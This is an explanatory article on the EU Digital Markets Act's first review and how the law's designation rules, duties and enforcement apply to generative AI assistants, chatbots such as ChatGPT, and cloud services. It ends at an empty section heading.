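# The EU Digital Markets Act review and its treatment of AI and cloud services

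## How the Digital Markets Act brings a service under its rules

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that places a fixed set of duties on the largest digital platforms. It binds only companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "gatekeepers", and only for the services listed in the Commission's decision. Apple, for example, is a gatekeeper for its iPhone operating system and its Safari browser but not for Apple Maps. The law entered into force on 1 November 2022, shortly before AI products reached a mass market, and its list of regulated services has no entry for generative AI. Cloud computing has been on the list from the start, but for more than three years no company was a gatekeeper for its cloud service. The Commission held consultations for its first review of the law in 2025 and reported on 28 April 2026. Respondents raised AI and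 cloud most prominently.

### Aims, enforcers and the difference from competition law

Article 1 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) states that the law's purpose is to ensure "contestable and fair markets in the digital sector" wherever gatekeepers are present. Contestability is the ability of rivals to enter a market, grow and challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. The law defines unfairness as an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users that gives the gatekeeper a disproportionate advantage. Low contestability and unfairness reinforce each other, because a platform without challengers can dictate terms, and harsh terms weaken potential challengers. Member states may not add their own duties for the same purpose, so a gatekeeper faces one set of rules instead of up to 27.

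The Commission is the sole enforcer. Its web page *The Digital Markets Act* describes a joint enforcement team from the Directorate-General for Competition (DG COMP) and the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). Executive Vice-Presidents Teresa Ribera and Henna Virkkunen share political responsibility, according to the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). National competition authorities can investigate possible breaches if their governments give them the power, but they hand their findings to the Commission, which alone decides whether to open proceedings.

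EU competition law already prohibits anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position, under Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Authorities enforce those rules case by case and after the fact. They examine the company's position in a market and the actual or potential effects of its conduct, and the company may argue that the conduct was efficient or objectively justified. In the DMA's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for the law, EU legislators justified adding to these rules on the grounds that such investigations are long and require extensive fact-finding, and that some gatekeepers are not dominant in the competition-law sense. The DMA instead sets duties in advance, which start six months after designation and apply whatever effect a practice has on a market. Competition law remains in force, and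 the Commission can still use it against conduct that the DMA does not cover.

The duties are in Articles 5, 6 and 7. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine a person's data across its services without consent, or stop business users from offering lower prices elsewhere. Article 6(7) requires free interoperability with the features of a designated operating system, and Article 6(5) restricts self-preferencing, which means treating one's own products better than rivals' on a platform one controls. The Commission can fine gatekeepers for breaches, and it fined Meta EUR 200 million in April 2025. Some duties apply to every designated service, but others depend on the category the Commission puts the service in. Article 6(11), which requires gatekeepers to share search data with rivals, applies only to search engines.

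### The closed list

Designation starts from a closed list of ten kinds of "core platform services" in Article 2(2). The European Commission cannot designate a service outside that list, however large it is. The Commission's review report, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), named the services designated up to that point.

| Core platform service | Services designated by 28 April 2026 |
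|---|---|
| Online intermediation (marketplaces, app stores and similar) | Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, Amazon Marketplace, Apple's App Store, Booking.com |
| Search engines | Google Search |
| Social networks | TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn |
| Video sharing | YouTube |
| Messaging ("number-independent interpersonal communications services") | WhatsApp, Messenger |
| Operating systems | Google Android, iOS, iPadOS, Windows |
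| Web browsers | Chrome, Safari |
| Virtual assistants | None |
| Cloud computing | None |
| Online advertising | Google, Amazon, Meta |

The legislators chose these ten services because most of them directly connect businesses with the public, and because they tend to have strong network effects, extreme economies of scale and users who find it hard to leave. According to the recitals, the definitions should be read in a technology-neutral way. The most important definition for AI is that of a virtual assistant, which is software that processes demands, tasks or questions in any form, including text and voice, and on that basis "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The DMA's definition of cloud computing comes from a 2016 directive on network security.

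### Three conditions and the numbers that stand in for them

Article 3(1) sets three further conditions for bringing a listed service under the rules. The company must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, the service must be an important gateway for business users to reach end users, and the company must hold an "entrenched and durable position" or foreseeably hold one soon.

Judging all that from scratch for every platform would be slow, so Article 3(2) attaches quantitative thresholds. The law presumes that a company meets the conditions if the figures are high enough:

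- for impact, EUR 7.5 billion or more in EU turnover in each of the three most recent financial years, or an average market value of EUR 75 billion or more in the latest one, with the same core platform service on offer in at least three member states;
- for the gateway condition, at least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year;
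- for durability, those same user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

Because of the three-year test, the presumption does not apply to a new service until the third financial year is complete, even if the service gains 100 million users in its first year.

The user figures depend heavily on how users are classified. A business user uses the service commercially to provide goods or services to end users. Everyone else is an end user, including a company that rents cloud capacity purely for its own purposes. An annex sets a counting rule for each category of service. For a virtual assistant, the end users are the people who engaged with it at least once in the month, and the business users are the developers who offered an application for it or made an existing application reachable through it. For cloud computing, the business users are those who provided their own cloud services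 hosted on the provider's infrastructure.

A company must check for itself whether it meets the thresholds, and notify the Commission within two months of meeting all of them. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company as a gatekeeper. If the company fails to notify and then withholds information the Commission requests, the Commission can designate it based on the information available.

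A company that passes the thresholds can still try to rebut the presumption. It bears the burden of proof, and the law treats success as exceptional. Only arguments tied to the numbers count, such as how far the service exceeds the user thresholds. Under the recitals, the Commission should disregard arguments about market definition or efficiency, which are standard in competition cases. If the company's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission can open a market investigation, a formal inquiry that it aims to finish within five months in this situation.

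Rebuttals have succeeded more often than the word "exceptional" suggests, so a service that passes the thresholds isn't always designated. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the evidence paper behind the review report, counted 15 rebuttals. The Commission had accepted seven outright and rejected three, and the other five led to market investigations. Gmail and Outlook.com avoided designation because email runs on open standards and, in the Commission's view, neither service in its current configuration was an important gateway. Apple Ads and Apple Maps passed the thresholds in November 2025, and the Commission decided against designating either in February 2026.

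The Commission reviews each gatekeeper's status at least every three years and can change a designation earlier if the facts change. It ended Facebook Marketplace's designation in April 2025, after Meta removed business users from the service and their number fell below 10,000.

### Qualitative designation

The presumption can also miss a company that really is a gateway. Article 3(8) covers this case: the Commission must designate a company that meets the three conditions of Article 3(1) even though it falls short of one or more thresholds. Here the Commission has to build the case itself, through a market investigation under Article 17. The factors open to it are:

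- the company's size and position, and the number of business users and end users;
- network effects and advantages from data;
- economies of scale and scope, including those from activity outside the EU;
- lock-in, for example through switching costs or habits that keep users from trying a second provider;
- a conglomerate or vertically integrated structure that lets the company subsidise one business from another or combine their data;
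- other structural features of the business or service.

The Commission need not use all of these factors, but it must consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. It must "endeavour" to send preliminary findings within six months and to finish within 12, so these are targets, not hard deadlines. The Commission brought Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, under the DMA this way in April 2024.

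A lighter set of duties is available for a company whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. The reasoning is that in some markets a leading company can get so far ahead that rivals can no longer catch up, and intervention then comes too late. The Commission can choose from a short list of duties, mostly ones that make it easier for users to switch providers or use several at once. This provision appears well suited to a fast-growing AI service, but the Commission had never used it as of April 2026.

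### Four routes for a new kind of service

The simplest way to bring a kind of service the legislators did not foresee under the Act is to fit it into one of the ten categories and designate it in the ordinary way, which requires no change in the law. If the service passes the thresholds, the process takes roughly ten months: two months for notification, 45 working days for the decision and six months for compliance. Qualitative designation takes about 18 months if the Commission meets its target. It is not settled whether a chatbot fits any of the ten definitions.

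AI can also come under the Act without a new designation. When a gatekeeper builds a new feature into a service that the Commission has already designated, the existing duties cover the feature too. In its questions and answers on the *DMA Review*, the Commission distinguishes AI that is an integral part of a designated service from AI that is a distinct service and might need its own designation. This distinction may be hard to draw, because under the annex on counting users, services that a company offers in an integrated way still count as separate if they belong to different categories or if people use them for different purposes. A feature that began as part of a search engine could presumably become a service in its own right. Where the duty is clear but the way to meet it is not, the Commission can open a specification proceeding under Article 8, which has a six-month deadline and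 ends in concrete measures for the gatekeeper, without a fine. Extending existing duties to new features works only for companies that are already gatekeepers, so it does not cover an AI developer with no designated service.

The Commission can also update the duties by delegated act, a measure it adopts without a new law and, in this case, within fairly tight limits set by Article 12. It may extend a duty to other listed categories, types of data or groups of users. It may add conditions to a duty or specify how gatekeepers must carry it out. It may also take a duty that governs dealings between a gatekeeper's core platform services and apply it to dealings between a core platform service and the company's other services, which could matter for an AI product that is not itself a core platform service. It may not add a category to Article 2(2) or create a duty of a wholly different kind.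 The practice being addressed must also limit contestability or be unfair in the same way as the practices the DMA already covers. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, each have two months to block a delegated act and can extend that period by another two.

The Commission can also use a delegated act to change how users are counted, and Article 12's requirement of a prior market investigation does not apply. Only legislation can change the user thresholds of 45 million and 10,000.

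Adding an eleventh category takes legislation as well. The Commission proposes an amendment, and Parliament and the Council have to adopt it.

The Commission must carry out a market investigation under Article 19 before it updates duties by delegated act, and the DMA designates the same procedure for preparing a new category of service. The Commission opens the investigation with a formal decision, may consult users of the services concerned, and must take account of relevant findings from competition cases. It has 18 months to publish a report, which goes to Parliament and the Council, where appropriate with a draft delegated act or a legislative proposal. The DMA took 21 months from proposal to signature. At that speed, an Article 19 investigation followed by an amendment would take more than three years, and the Commission could begin designating companies in the new category only after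 that. Article 53 offers a possible shortcut because it allows the Commission to make legislative proposals directly after a review.

### What a review must assess

Article 53 required the first review by 3 May 2026 and requires another every three years. Each review must assess whether the DMA has achieved its aims and how it has affected end users and business users, especially small and medium-sized firms. It must establish whether the rules need to change, including the list of core platform services, the duties and their enforcement. It must also consider whether to extend the interoperability duty for messaging services to social networks.

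When the report appeared, there were seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) with 23 designated services. The duties had applied to the earliest of them for just over two years. No company had ever notified a virtual assistant as meeting the thresholds. The major cloud providers had told the Commission in 2023 that they did not meet the thresholds either, but by the time of the report Amazon and Microsoft were under investigation for qualitative designation. The Commission concluded that the law needed no amendment. No cloud service was designated until 8 December 2026, when the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure and gave the two companies six months to comply, as the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 reported in *欧盟将亚马逊和微软的云服务列为“守门人”规则监管对象* (2026).

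## What the 2025 consultation asked, what was demanded and how the Commission answered

The European Commission opened a general consultation for the review on 3 July 2025, with a deadline of 24 September. Its announcement, *Consultation on the first review of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), gave the rollout of AI-powered services as an example of the challenges the law had to be ready for. The consultation's 12 questions covered the whole law, from the list of core platform services to access to case files. On 27 August the Commission added a separate questionnaire on AI, as Eunews reported in *EU Commission seeks feedback on how the DMA can support fair, contestable* (2025). It also ran an open call for evidence.

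Most of the 11 questions on AI were about respondents' own experience. The Commission asked whether they used AI products from gatekeepers or from other companies, how they chose between them, and whether AI developers relied on the gatekeepers' regulated services. It asked developers to name the main obstacles to building and selling AI, and suggested some, such as computing capacity, data, cloud services, operating systems and foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on). It also asked which DMA duties might help. It did not directly ask whether generative AI should become a regulated category. Many respondents nevertheless raised AI in the general consultation, where the first question was about the list of regulated categories.

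The European Commission's staff counted 290 replies to the general consultation, 97 to the AI questionnaire and 62 to the call for evidence. Businesses and trade associations sent more than half of the AI replies. Only two gatekeepers answered the AI questionnaire directly, but about 35% of respondents declared a link to one, which could be as little as a software licence or an ordinary cloud contract. The replies were mainly qualitative, so they are good evidence of what companies and organisations wanted but weak evidence of how much harm gatekeepers were doing in AI markets. The Commission published the replies and a summary on 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *DMA Review Moves Forward* (2026).

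### The problems respondents and regulators described

The complaints about AI mostly concerned the gatekeepers' existing platforms. Respondents wrote that making an independent AI service work with an operating system or another core platform service was difficult or expensive, and some wanted common technical standards. Several also accused gatekeepers of self-preferencing by building their own models so deeply into their products that rivals never get the chance to supply the same function. Some wanted the DMA to prohibit such integration where it amounts to self-preferencing or tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

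Respondents disagreed more about access to data. Several worried that gatekeepers hold large proprietary datasets and use their platforms to impose data-sharing conditions on business users. Others thought that public datasets made the problem manageable. Respondents were similarly divided over cloud computing. Many independent AI developers depend on the hyperscalers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) to train and run their models, and respondents feared that these developers would become locked in. A smaller group replied that cloud markets were not prone to tipping, where one or a few firms take nearly the whole market.

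The last of the Commission's five themes, closer cooperation between regulators, came largely from the regulators themselves. The DMA's High-Level Group brings together EU bodies and networks responsible for telecoms, data protection, competition, consumer protection and media. Its sub-group on AI had been discussing the subject since April 2025, before the consultation opened. The full group adopted its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025, according to the staff, although the Commission's notice of the meeting, *Fifth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2025), has the date 12 December.

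On data, the regulators leaned towards the respondents who were worried. They wrote that public data is useful for developing AI, but that data from users' interactions appears to be key to keeping the sector contestable, and gatekeepers do not share it. Exclusive partnerships combined with this data could give gatekeepers an "unmatchable advantage". The regulators also acknowledged that it was unclear how far the DMA covers AI services. They suggested treating AI as a general-purpose technology embedded across digital markets, because its use does not seem limited to one type of service. This fits poorly with the demand for a single generative AI category. They did not propose amending the DMA, and the paper's main practical result was a mandate for the sub-group to keep working on cooperation, including in enforcement.

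### Enforce, amend or hold back

The Commission sorted opinions on whether the DMA can handle these problems into three "schools of thought". It said "many" respondents called for enforcement, "a large number" for amendment and "a smaller set" for caution. It gave no counts, so it is unclear whether more respondents favoured enforcement or amendment.

Supporters of enforcement argued that the current law can deal with most of the challenges gatekeepers' AI creates. In the general consultation, many academics, small firms and civil society organisations said that existing categories, such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, already cover new AI functions. If they are right, the Commission can act years sooner than it could under an amended law. They wanted it to use Article 6(7) to open operating systems to rival AI services, and Article 6(11) to give rivals search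 data. They also wanted it to designate the big cloud providers, and several asked for guidance on how the duties apply to AI. Direct competitors of companies such as Apple, Google and Meta were more concerned with how the Commission applied the law, and complained of slow processes and gatekeepers' delaying tactics, as Agence Europe reported in *Direct competitors of digital giants criticise European Commission’s poor implementation of DMA*.

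The best argument for amending the DMA is that the three-year user test is slow for a chatbot, which may not fit any listed category anyway. Some respondents therefore wanted a shorter look-back period and a new category for generative AI, covering models and chatbots. Others preferred to widen the definition of a search engine. In *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025), Open Future accepted that the DMA already provides a basis for acting on AI inside a core platform service, but wanted to extend the approach further.

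Respondents also proposed changes to gatekeepers' duties. Some wanted gatekeepers to share chatbot histories, which would presumably make it easier for users to move to a rival without starting again. Another proposal was to share model parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. This is a much heavier demand, because a company that hands over its parameters gives away much of the model. EFAA, a federation of accountants and auditors for smaller firms, made a milder request for proportionate and secure access to gatekeepers' non-personal data on non-discriminatory terms. Other respondents wanted to extend Article 6(12), which requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to some gatekeeper services, to the licensing of content. Publishers asked for an explicit ban on self-preferencing in AI services.

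Gatekeepers and organisations linked to them made up much of the cautious camp. They argued that competition in AI is strong and that the sector lacks the structural problems of older digital markets. They also warned that the Commission would stifle innovation if it extended the law without clear evidence that any AI service acts as a gatekeeper. The point about evidence is fair, given how little quantitative material the consultation produced. The competition argument is less convincing for AI that a gatekeeper builds into a phone or a search engine, because rival developers, however numerous, may have no comparable way to reach that product's users.

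### Parliament and national governments

Before the review ended, representatives of France, Germany and the Netherlands backed adding AI as a core platform service, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act*. They also wanted the Commission to designate certain cloud providers on qualitative grounds, because large AI models need so much computing power.

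The European Parliament started out closer to those who wanted stronger enforcement. Its Internal Market Committee adopted a draft resolution on 24 March 2026 by 33 votes to 2, with 11 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs point to “new challenges” posed by generative AI and cloud computing*. In the plenary debate on 28 April, the day of the review report, members pressed the Commission to apply the DMA faster and more strictly and to resist US political pressure, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*.

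The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), in its final text of 30 April, describes AI search and assistant tools as "new gateways to information, commerce and digital services". Its examples are Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, Apple's Siri, Meta's WhatsApp AI, Amazon's Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot, which all belong to companies that were already gatekeepers. It does not list OpenAI's ChatGPT. Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether gatekeepers use such tools to undermine contestability, for example through default settings. It also wanted the review to avoid reopening the DMA's scope unless enforcement gaps or significant market developments clearly justified doing so. Members voted two days after the report but still called the review "forthcoming", so the resolution is poor evidence of what they thought of the outcome.

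Parliament responded to the outcome on 7 July in its resolution *Competition policy* (2026). It welcomed the report's publication and noted its conclusion, but took a firmer line on both AI and cloud services. It stated that the duties for cloud services "must be updated", and it asked the Commission to assess in the "upcoming" review whether the list of core platform services reflects market realities, including AI models and chatbots. The next review is due in 2029. Parliament did not endorse a new category, and it warned in the same resolution against unnecessary expansion of obligations. Neither resolution binds the Commission.

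### The verdict

In its review report of 28 April 2026, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026), the European Commission judged the DMA still "fit for purpose" and saw no need to amend it for now, mainly because too little time had passed. Gatekeepers had had to comply only since March 2024, businesses and users had just begun to use the new opportunities, and the Commission's staff considered the evidence too limited for a legislative revision.

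The Commission also argued that the law was working. More than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, had adopted new tools for moving users' data between services. For some gatekeepers, over 45% of users refused to let the company combine their personal data. The staff defended the designation thresholds by arguing that rebuttals and qualitative designation correct errors in both directions. They gave the same answer to respondents who wanted a shorter look-back period.

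These reasons support leaving the existing duties alone for now, but two years of experience with consent screens and data transfers can't settle whether the list is missing a category, such as chatbots. For AI and cloud, the Commission mainly argued that it can adapt the DMA with its existing powers and use other laws, including competition law, for the rest. That approach works better for some demands than for others. The right-hand column below applies the rules on designation and delegated acts to each demand, and some of its entries are uncertain.

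| Demand | Possible without new legislation? |
|---|---|
| Designate large cloud providers | Yes, qualitatively |
| Designate AI assistants | Yes, if they fit the definition of a virtual assistant and meet the conditions |
| Add a generative AI category | No |
| Widen the definition of a search engine | No |
| Shorten the three-year look-back | No, but qualitative designation does not depend on it |
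| Make gatekeepers share chat histories | Perhaps, by extending an existing data duty |
| Make gatekeepers share model parameters | Doubtful, because this may be a wholly different kind of duty |
| Require fair terms for content licensing | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Ban self-preferencing in AI explicitly | Probably, at least in part |

### Whether existing tools are enough

The European branch of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopoly power, called the verdict wrong. It wanted the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants immediately and to open a formal investigation into whether the list needs new categories, such as foundation models. It also wanted new or revised duties against restricting access to models, setting discriminatory terms for connecting to them and tying AI to other services. The institute welcomed the plans for cloud designation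 but argued that the Commission must adapt the duties before they can work for cloud providers.

As the Commission maintained, the present law allows much of this, but the Commission had not used the strongest of those powers for AI. It had opened three market investigations into cloud computing five months before the report. For AI services, it promised to monitor the market and to consider designations and updated duties, while two proceedings on Google's existing duties continued. The institute's complaint that the review commits the Commission to no concrete measures on AI is accurate for designation and new categories, but somewhat too strong if it includes the Google proceedings.

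The case for waiting is stronger for a new category than for an investigation. A badly drawn category would be hard to correct once it was law, and AI products were changing quickly. An Article 19 investigation imposes no duties and would produce some of the evidence that the cautious camp found missing. However, if the Commission proposed a generative AI category only after the 2029 review, and the amendment took 21 months, as the DMA did, the category would not exist until about early 2031. Competition law can fill some of the gap until then, but in the same report the Commission wrote that case-by-case competition enforcement would have taken significantly longer than the DMA to deliver comparable benefits.

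Other critics focused on enforcement, which matters more once the Commission has decided to rely on the existing rules. By the time of the report, the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings. Two had ended in fines, one had closed after Apple changed its practices, and four were still open. Aline Blankertz of the campaign group Rebalance Now objected that the review did not address US pressure to weaken enforcement, according to Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026). Anselm Küsters, in *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, found that overall DMA activity rose by 18% after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, while formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. He interprets this as a retreat from proactive enforcement. The numbers are consistent with that, but they don't show how much of the change was due to political pressure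 rather than the ordinary timing of cases.

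## Generative AI: which rules already apply and whether chatbots can be designated

Under the unamended DMA, the rules for an AI product depend on how a company offers it. A gatekeeper's duties for a designated service also cover AI built into that service, such as the summaries at the top of Google Search. The DMA's duties don't apply to a stand-alone chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT unless the Commission designates it, and the Commission had apparently not designated any by early December 2026.

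### Default settings and the Copilot key

Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to let people uninstall non-essential apps and change default settings easily. In some cases they must also show a choice screen, a list of rival providers from which the user picks a default. These rules could help rival AI assistants, but according to the European Commission's staff, gatekeepers must show choice screens only for search engines, browsers and virtual assistants that the Commission has designated. It has designated no virtual assistant, so Google does not have to show Android users a choice screen with alternatives to Gemini, its own AI assistant.

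The most concrete result so far is a small change to the key that opens Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, on some Windows keyboards. Users can now set the key to open a competitor's service instead. Microsoft made the change after regular talks with the Commission, without a formal proceeding. Commission staff class it as interoperability under Article 6(7), although for users it works like a new default setting. People who never change their settings will presumably still get Copilot.

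The staff are also watching new browsers and chatbots with built-in search, because these change how people look for information. People who mostly ask a chatbot benefit less from a choice between search engines.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) had produced little on Android. Google had received 57 public requests by 18 March 2026 and, by the staff's count, had released no solution for any of them. Apple had released solutions for 22 of the requests it received.

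On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened a specification proceeding on the Android features that Google's own AI services use. On 27 April it proposed measures that would let rival AI services carry out tasks in other apps, such as sending an email through the user's preferred email app or ordering food (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android*, 2026).

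The binding decision followed on 16 July. Users will be able to call up their preferred assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and have it book a taxi in an app, suggest replies in a chat or answer questions about a place they recently visited. They will start to see the changes from July 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The trade site btw.media counted 11 Android functions that Google must open, including AI models that run on the phone. About 60% of EU users have an Android device, so the decision is a substantial answer to the complaint that rival assistants can't match Gemini's access. Rivals still start behind Gemini, however, because they have to build the integrations and persuade people to switch.

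Critics objected on security grounds. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, warned in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published before the final decision, that the EU was regulating AI "into insecurity". The concern has some merit, because an assistant that knows what a user is doing on a phone and can act in other apps could do real damage if it were malicious or badly built. But Gemini already has this access, so the added risk comes from extending it to more companies, some of which may have weaker security than Google. The Commission maintains that the measures include robust safeguards for privacy, security and device integrity. These safeguards are hard to judge before rivals start using the features.

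### Sharing Google's search data

The Commission opened the second specification proceeding, on Article 6(11), on the same day. Google had already offered rivals a licence to a dataset from its search engine, but there was no meaningful uptake. Potential users complained that the dataset was too narrow, that Google's anonymisation made it less useful and that the terms, including the price, were unfair. They also wanted confirmation that chatbots with a search component could apply for a licence.

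The Commission proposed measures on 16 April and adopted its decision together with the one on Android. Google must share the same data it collects to optimise its own search, and chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive it. Google must first anonymise the data using a multi-layered method, and must charge according to a set formula. Before sharing, it may assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. Sharing starts in January 2027.

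Anonymisation is probably the hardest part, because stronger protection tends to remove the detail that makes search data valuable. The Commission kept the power to amend this part of the decision, including after independent evaluations. The data should help a chatbot find and rank web pages, but an AI developer without a search product has no right to it.

The Commission finished both proceedings within the six-month deadline, but Android users will wait about 18 months from the start of the proceedings to see any change. Google had a little over two months to challenge the decisions in court. Apple challenged both specification decisions it received in 2025.

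### Personal data and AI training

Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a person's consent to combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or to use the data across them. The European Commission reported in April 2026 that its talks with gatekeepers on this duty had focused on training AI models and on "grounding", which means giving a model outside information to base its answers on. None of the seven non-compliance proceedings it had opened by then concerned AI training.

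Consent could matter a lot here, because refusal rates on some gatekeepers' existing consent screens reach 90%. But the duty to obtain consent applies to data that moves between services, so its effect depends on whether the AI counts as a separate service. Meta might need consent to use Instagram data for a separate chatbot but not for a feature inside Instagram. It is also unsettled whether mixing many people's data in one training set counts as "combining" it under the law.

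Article 6(2) separately prohibits gatekeepers from using their business users' non-public data to compete with those users. The staff consider that this prohibition may apply when a gatekeeper uses such data for a competing AI service.

### AI Overviews in Google Search

Article 6(5) prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own services above similar services from other companies. Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results page, in the EU in late March 2025 and the more conversational AI Mode in October. Several trade associations argue that both are distinct from online search and get preferential treatment on Google's page. Media companies complain that fewer readers click through to their sites.

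The self-preferencing argument works only if AI Overviews is a separate service. If it is just a new way of presenting search results, Google has no second service to favour. When an AI feature counts as part of a designated service, the duties for that service cover it automatically, but those on self-preferencing and on moving data between services become harder to enforce against it.

As of April 2026 the Commission had not taken a public position on this point. It considered Alphabet, Google's parent company, responsible for making AI Overviews comply, and was monitoring its compliance. It also had an open self-preferencing case against Google Search, but the preliminary findings of 19 March 2025 concerned services such as shopping, hotel booking, transport and sports results. The Commission issued them shortly before AI Overviews reached the EU.

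### Virtual assistant or search engine?

A stand-alone chatbot could plausibly fall into two of the ten existing categories. One is the virtual assistant, which must process demands, tasks or questions and, on that basis, give access to other services or control devices. Every chatbot does the first part, but one that only writes text from its own model does not do the second. A chatbot that books a taxi through another company's app does both, at least on a natural reading of the definition. The Android decision will let rival assistants do this, so a company that uses its new rights against Google may bring its own product closer to designation.

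Another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has made the search engine category more plausible. The DSA deals with illegal content and the wider risks that large online services pose to society, and it has its own definition of a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition because it was about to gain web access and could then search "in principle, all websites", as they recount in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI has since built search fully into ChatGPT. The DMA's definition, which comes from a 2019 regulation on online platforms, is worded almost identically to the DSA's.

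The search data decision supports the same conclusion, and it concerns the DMA itself. Article 6(11) entitles only providers of online search engines to Google's data. By making chatbots with search functions eligible, the Commission has in effect accepted that they can be search engines under the DMA. It might still read the term more narrowly when imposing duties than when granting rights, but it would have to explain why.

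The choice of category changes both the count of users and the duties that follow.

| | Virtual assistant | Online search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Function that matters | Giving access to other services or controlling devices | Searching the web |
| End users | People who engaged with the assistant at least once in the month | People who engaged with the search engine at least once in the month |
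| Business users | Developers with an application for the assistant or reachable through it | Businesses with websites in the search engine's index |
| Examples of duties specific to the category | Interoperability with the assistant's features | Sharing search data with rivals; fair terms of access for business users |

### ChatGPT and the thresholds

OpenAI meets the financial threshold because investors value it at far more than EUR 75 billion. It also reported about 159.1 million "average monthly recipients" of ChatGPT search in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). That is more than three times the DMA's threshold of 45 million end users, but OpenAI produced the number for the DSA, and it does not by itself establish that ChatGPT meets the DMA test.

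One reason is that the two laws count users differently. The DSA figure is a six-month average of "recipients", who can be individuals or businesses, while the DMA uses financial years and counts end users and business users separately. ChatGPT search is so far above 45 million that the DMA's method is unlikely to bring it below that number. The DSA figure also leaves out people who chat without searching, who might count if the Commission treated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant.

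The DMA also requires 10,000 business users, a number the DSA figure does not include. If ChatGPT is classed as a search engine, it should meet this threshold easily, since any broad index of the web contains far more business websites than that. This could be disputed, however, if ChatGPT draws on another company's index. The threshold would be harder to meet for a virtual assistant, because OpenAI would need 10,000 business users in the EU that offer applications for ChatGPT or make their own applications accessible through it.

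The three-year rule causes the longest delay. If 2025 was the first financial year in which ChatGPT search met both user thresholds, the third would end in December 2027. OpenAI would then have until the end of February 2028 to notify, and the duties would apply from around November 2028. If the first year was 2026, each date would be a year later. Qualitative designation avoids the three-year wait, but even if an investigation opened in January 2027 and met its 12-month target, the duties would not apply until mid-2028.

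### What the DSA designation implies

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect these duties to apply from January 2027. None of the duties requires OpenAI to open ChatGPT to competitors.

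The designation shows that the Commission is willing to classify at least part of ChatGPT as a search engine. It is less clear how much of the product this covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", because people can chat with the model without searching the web, and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", but acknowledge that the test would be more demanding. Designation under the DSA depends mainly on size, while the DMA also applies the gateway and durability conditions.

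OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a poor gateway because it often answers the question itself instead of sending people to a business. Gmail and Outlook.com avoided designation partly on gateway grounds. But ChatGPT selects and ranks the sources it cites, which affects how many readers publishers reach. A few weeks before the DSA designation, OpenAI also announced that advertisers across Europe would be able to place ads in ChatGPT. Advertising connects businesses directly with ChatGPT's users, so the case for treating ChatGPT as a gateway will probably get stronger as its advertising grows. Durability looks harder to prove because the market changes so quickly.

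### The case for a new category and the Commission's position

A dedicated category would avoid splitting one product between search and assistance, and it would cover chatbots that do neither. European Commission staff provided part of the case for it when they found that several layers of the AI industry show strong economies of scale and network effects, vertical integration and an ability to connect many businesses with many end users. These are much the same features that led legislators to choose the original ten services.

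The gap is shrinking for consumer chatbots, though, as they gain search and the ability to act in other apps. It is wider for foundation models that companies license to developers. Developers mainly use these models as components of their own products, so the models are a poor fit for the DMA's idea of a gateway between businesses and end users. A new category for them would probably need a different test as well as a new definition.

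In the review report, the European Commission promised to "further assess" whether some AI services need to be designated as virtual assistants, and to consider updating duties in relation to AI. In the staff document, it also plans to monitor whether an Article 19 market investigation is needed to assess adding AI services as a new core platform service. Neither commitment has a deadline, and both could end without any action. The plans mention designation only as virtual assistants, although the decisions of July and August 2026 have since strengthened the case for treating some chatbots as search engines. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not opened a designation investigation or an Article 19 investigation into AI services.

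### Where competition law takes over

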